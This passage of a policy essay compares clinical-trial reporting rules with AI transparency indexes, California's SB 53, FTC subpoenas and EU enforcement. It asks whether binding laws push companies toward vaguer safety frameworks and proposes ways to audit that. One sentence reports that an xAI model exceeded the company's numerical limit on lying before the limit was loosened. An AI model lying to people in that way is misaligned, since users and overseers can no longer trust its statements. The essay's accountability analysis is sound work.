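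TranspariMED partly blames the law's drafting, because FDA staff must study each trial's files to determine whether the law applies. In March 2026 the agency tried to get around this by emailing more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results, asking them to comply voluntarily (FDA, 2026). TranspariMED expects the emails to bring in hundreds of results and plans to count them. The count would help show whether a mass reminder can prompt reporting as individual letters did.

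### What the AI indexes can show

There is much less evidence about AI companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

The 2024 edition is the most encouraging. The researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These disclosures were part of the exercise, so they can fairly be credited to the index. The later fall is harder to interpret because the 2025 edition used new indicators and covered different companies.

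The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Four of these concern safety frameworks and cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Anthropic received the highest framework grade, a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. Seven reviewers gave the grades using their own weights.

The grades can be hard to trace to evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D- in this category and DeepSeek got F, although none of the three has a published framework, according to the index. The reviewers may have had good reasons, such as differences in the companies' other safeguards, but the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't see how the panel arrived at the difference.

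Of the eight companies that the institute also graded in winter 2025, only Meta improved its overall grade, while four did worse and three stayed the same. The index may still have helped, since grades might have been lower without it. Even a general improvement would not have shown that the index worked, because over the same months companies were also preparing for new laws, reacting to rivals and dealing with security incidents.

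Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its company survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that five of the nine companies had answered it, when at first there had been almost no interest. Answering a survey is a form of disclosure, but it doesn't show that a company has changed its system cards.

Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. Mistral's customers decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to add. The objection is fair for some indicators, including one on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning (further training that can remove them), because safeguards are very difficult to protect once anyone can download the weights. But it doesn't explain the F for Mistral's framework, because a company can publish its risk thresholds and test results before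 releasing weights, just as it can before opening a chatbot to the public.

With little extra work, auditors could get better evidence of whether their questions cause companies to report more. Suppose an audit of several system cards produces 40 items coded "not found". The auditor picks 20 at random, asks the companies about those first, and asks about the other 20 a month later. If the companies have by then published ten of the first 20 results but only two of the others, asking has probably raised the publication rate from 10% to 50%. A company asked about some items might also fix the others, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Every company would still have a chance to reply before the auditor published anything.

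### Enforcement so far

California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but it doesn't seem to have announced a penalty under the Act. It sued OpenAI in November under other state laws.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices in the United States, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Such an investigation could cover misleading statements in a system card even if the company had never named the relevant framework under SB 53.

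The EU's AI Office has had its full enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million, far more than SB 53's maximum. But these powers are only four months old, and the FDA's experience suggests that a regulator may not use the fines available to it.

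### Does the law reward vaguer promises?

SB 53 requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves. Because vague promises are hard to break, the law may give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which would make their system cards harder to audit.

The fine is probably a weak motive. If a company thought it had a one in ten chance of missing a promise, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000, which is trivial for the large companies that face the Act's heaviest duties. Its lawyers are more likely to worry about lawsuits, subpoenas and bad publicity, and a precise promise makes all three easier to bring about.

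Some recent changes fit this explanation. xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general statement after releasing a model that exceeded the limit. OpenAI hedged its use of risk tiers in the framework it wrote to address legal duties. Model Republic criticized Anthropic's compliance framework as too easy to satisfy.

The law gives companies an incentive to write vaguer frameworks, but nobody seems to have shown that it has had that effect, and there are other explanations for the changes. Google dropped "2x" from its threshold for AI research months before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic attributes its own loosening to ambiguous evidence and competition, and xAI hasn't publicly explained its change. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated "fuller frameworks" as legal deadlines approached, but it criticises the same frameworks for sometimes lacking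 numerical thresholds, so a framework can evidently get longer without getting more precise.

An auditor could test this with the specificity measure, the share of a framework's commitments that outsiders can check. The test would compare frameworks that the law binds with voluntary ones over the same period:

$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{bound, after}} - S_{\text{bound, before}}) - (S_{\text{voluntary, after}} - S_{\text{voluntary, before}})$$

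If specificity fell from 60% to 45% in the bound frameworks and from 60% to 55% in the voluntary ones, the estimated effect of the law would be −10 percentage points. With so few companies, one unusual revision could produce that result. Also, some of the bound documents, including OpenAI's Governance Framework, have no earlier version to compare them with.

One remedy is for the state to set a minimum level of detail for frameworks. According to Singer and colleagues, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The Future of Life Institute wants measurable thresholds tied to levels of risk, which the EU's Code of Practice already asks of its signatories. More detail would make audits easier, but a number that a company picks under deadline pressure may have little to do with the danger.

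Under US clinical trial law, sponsors are responsible for the accuracy of their own registry entries, so a sponsor whose entry wrongly makes a trial look overdue is still in breach, as DeVito and colleagues explain. California could similarly hold AI companies to the stricter reading of any commitment that can reasonably be read two ways. That rule would have given OpenAI good reason to clarify its safeguards table before it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies could still respond by promising very little in clear language, so the rule would work only alongside minimum requirements that companies don't write themselves.
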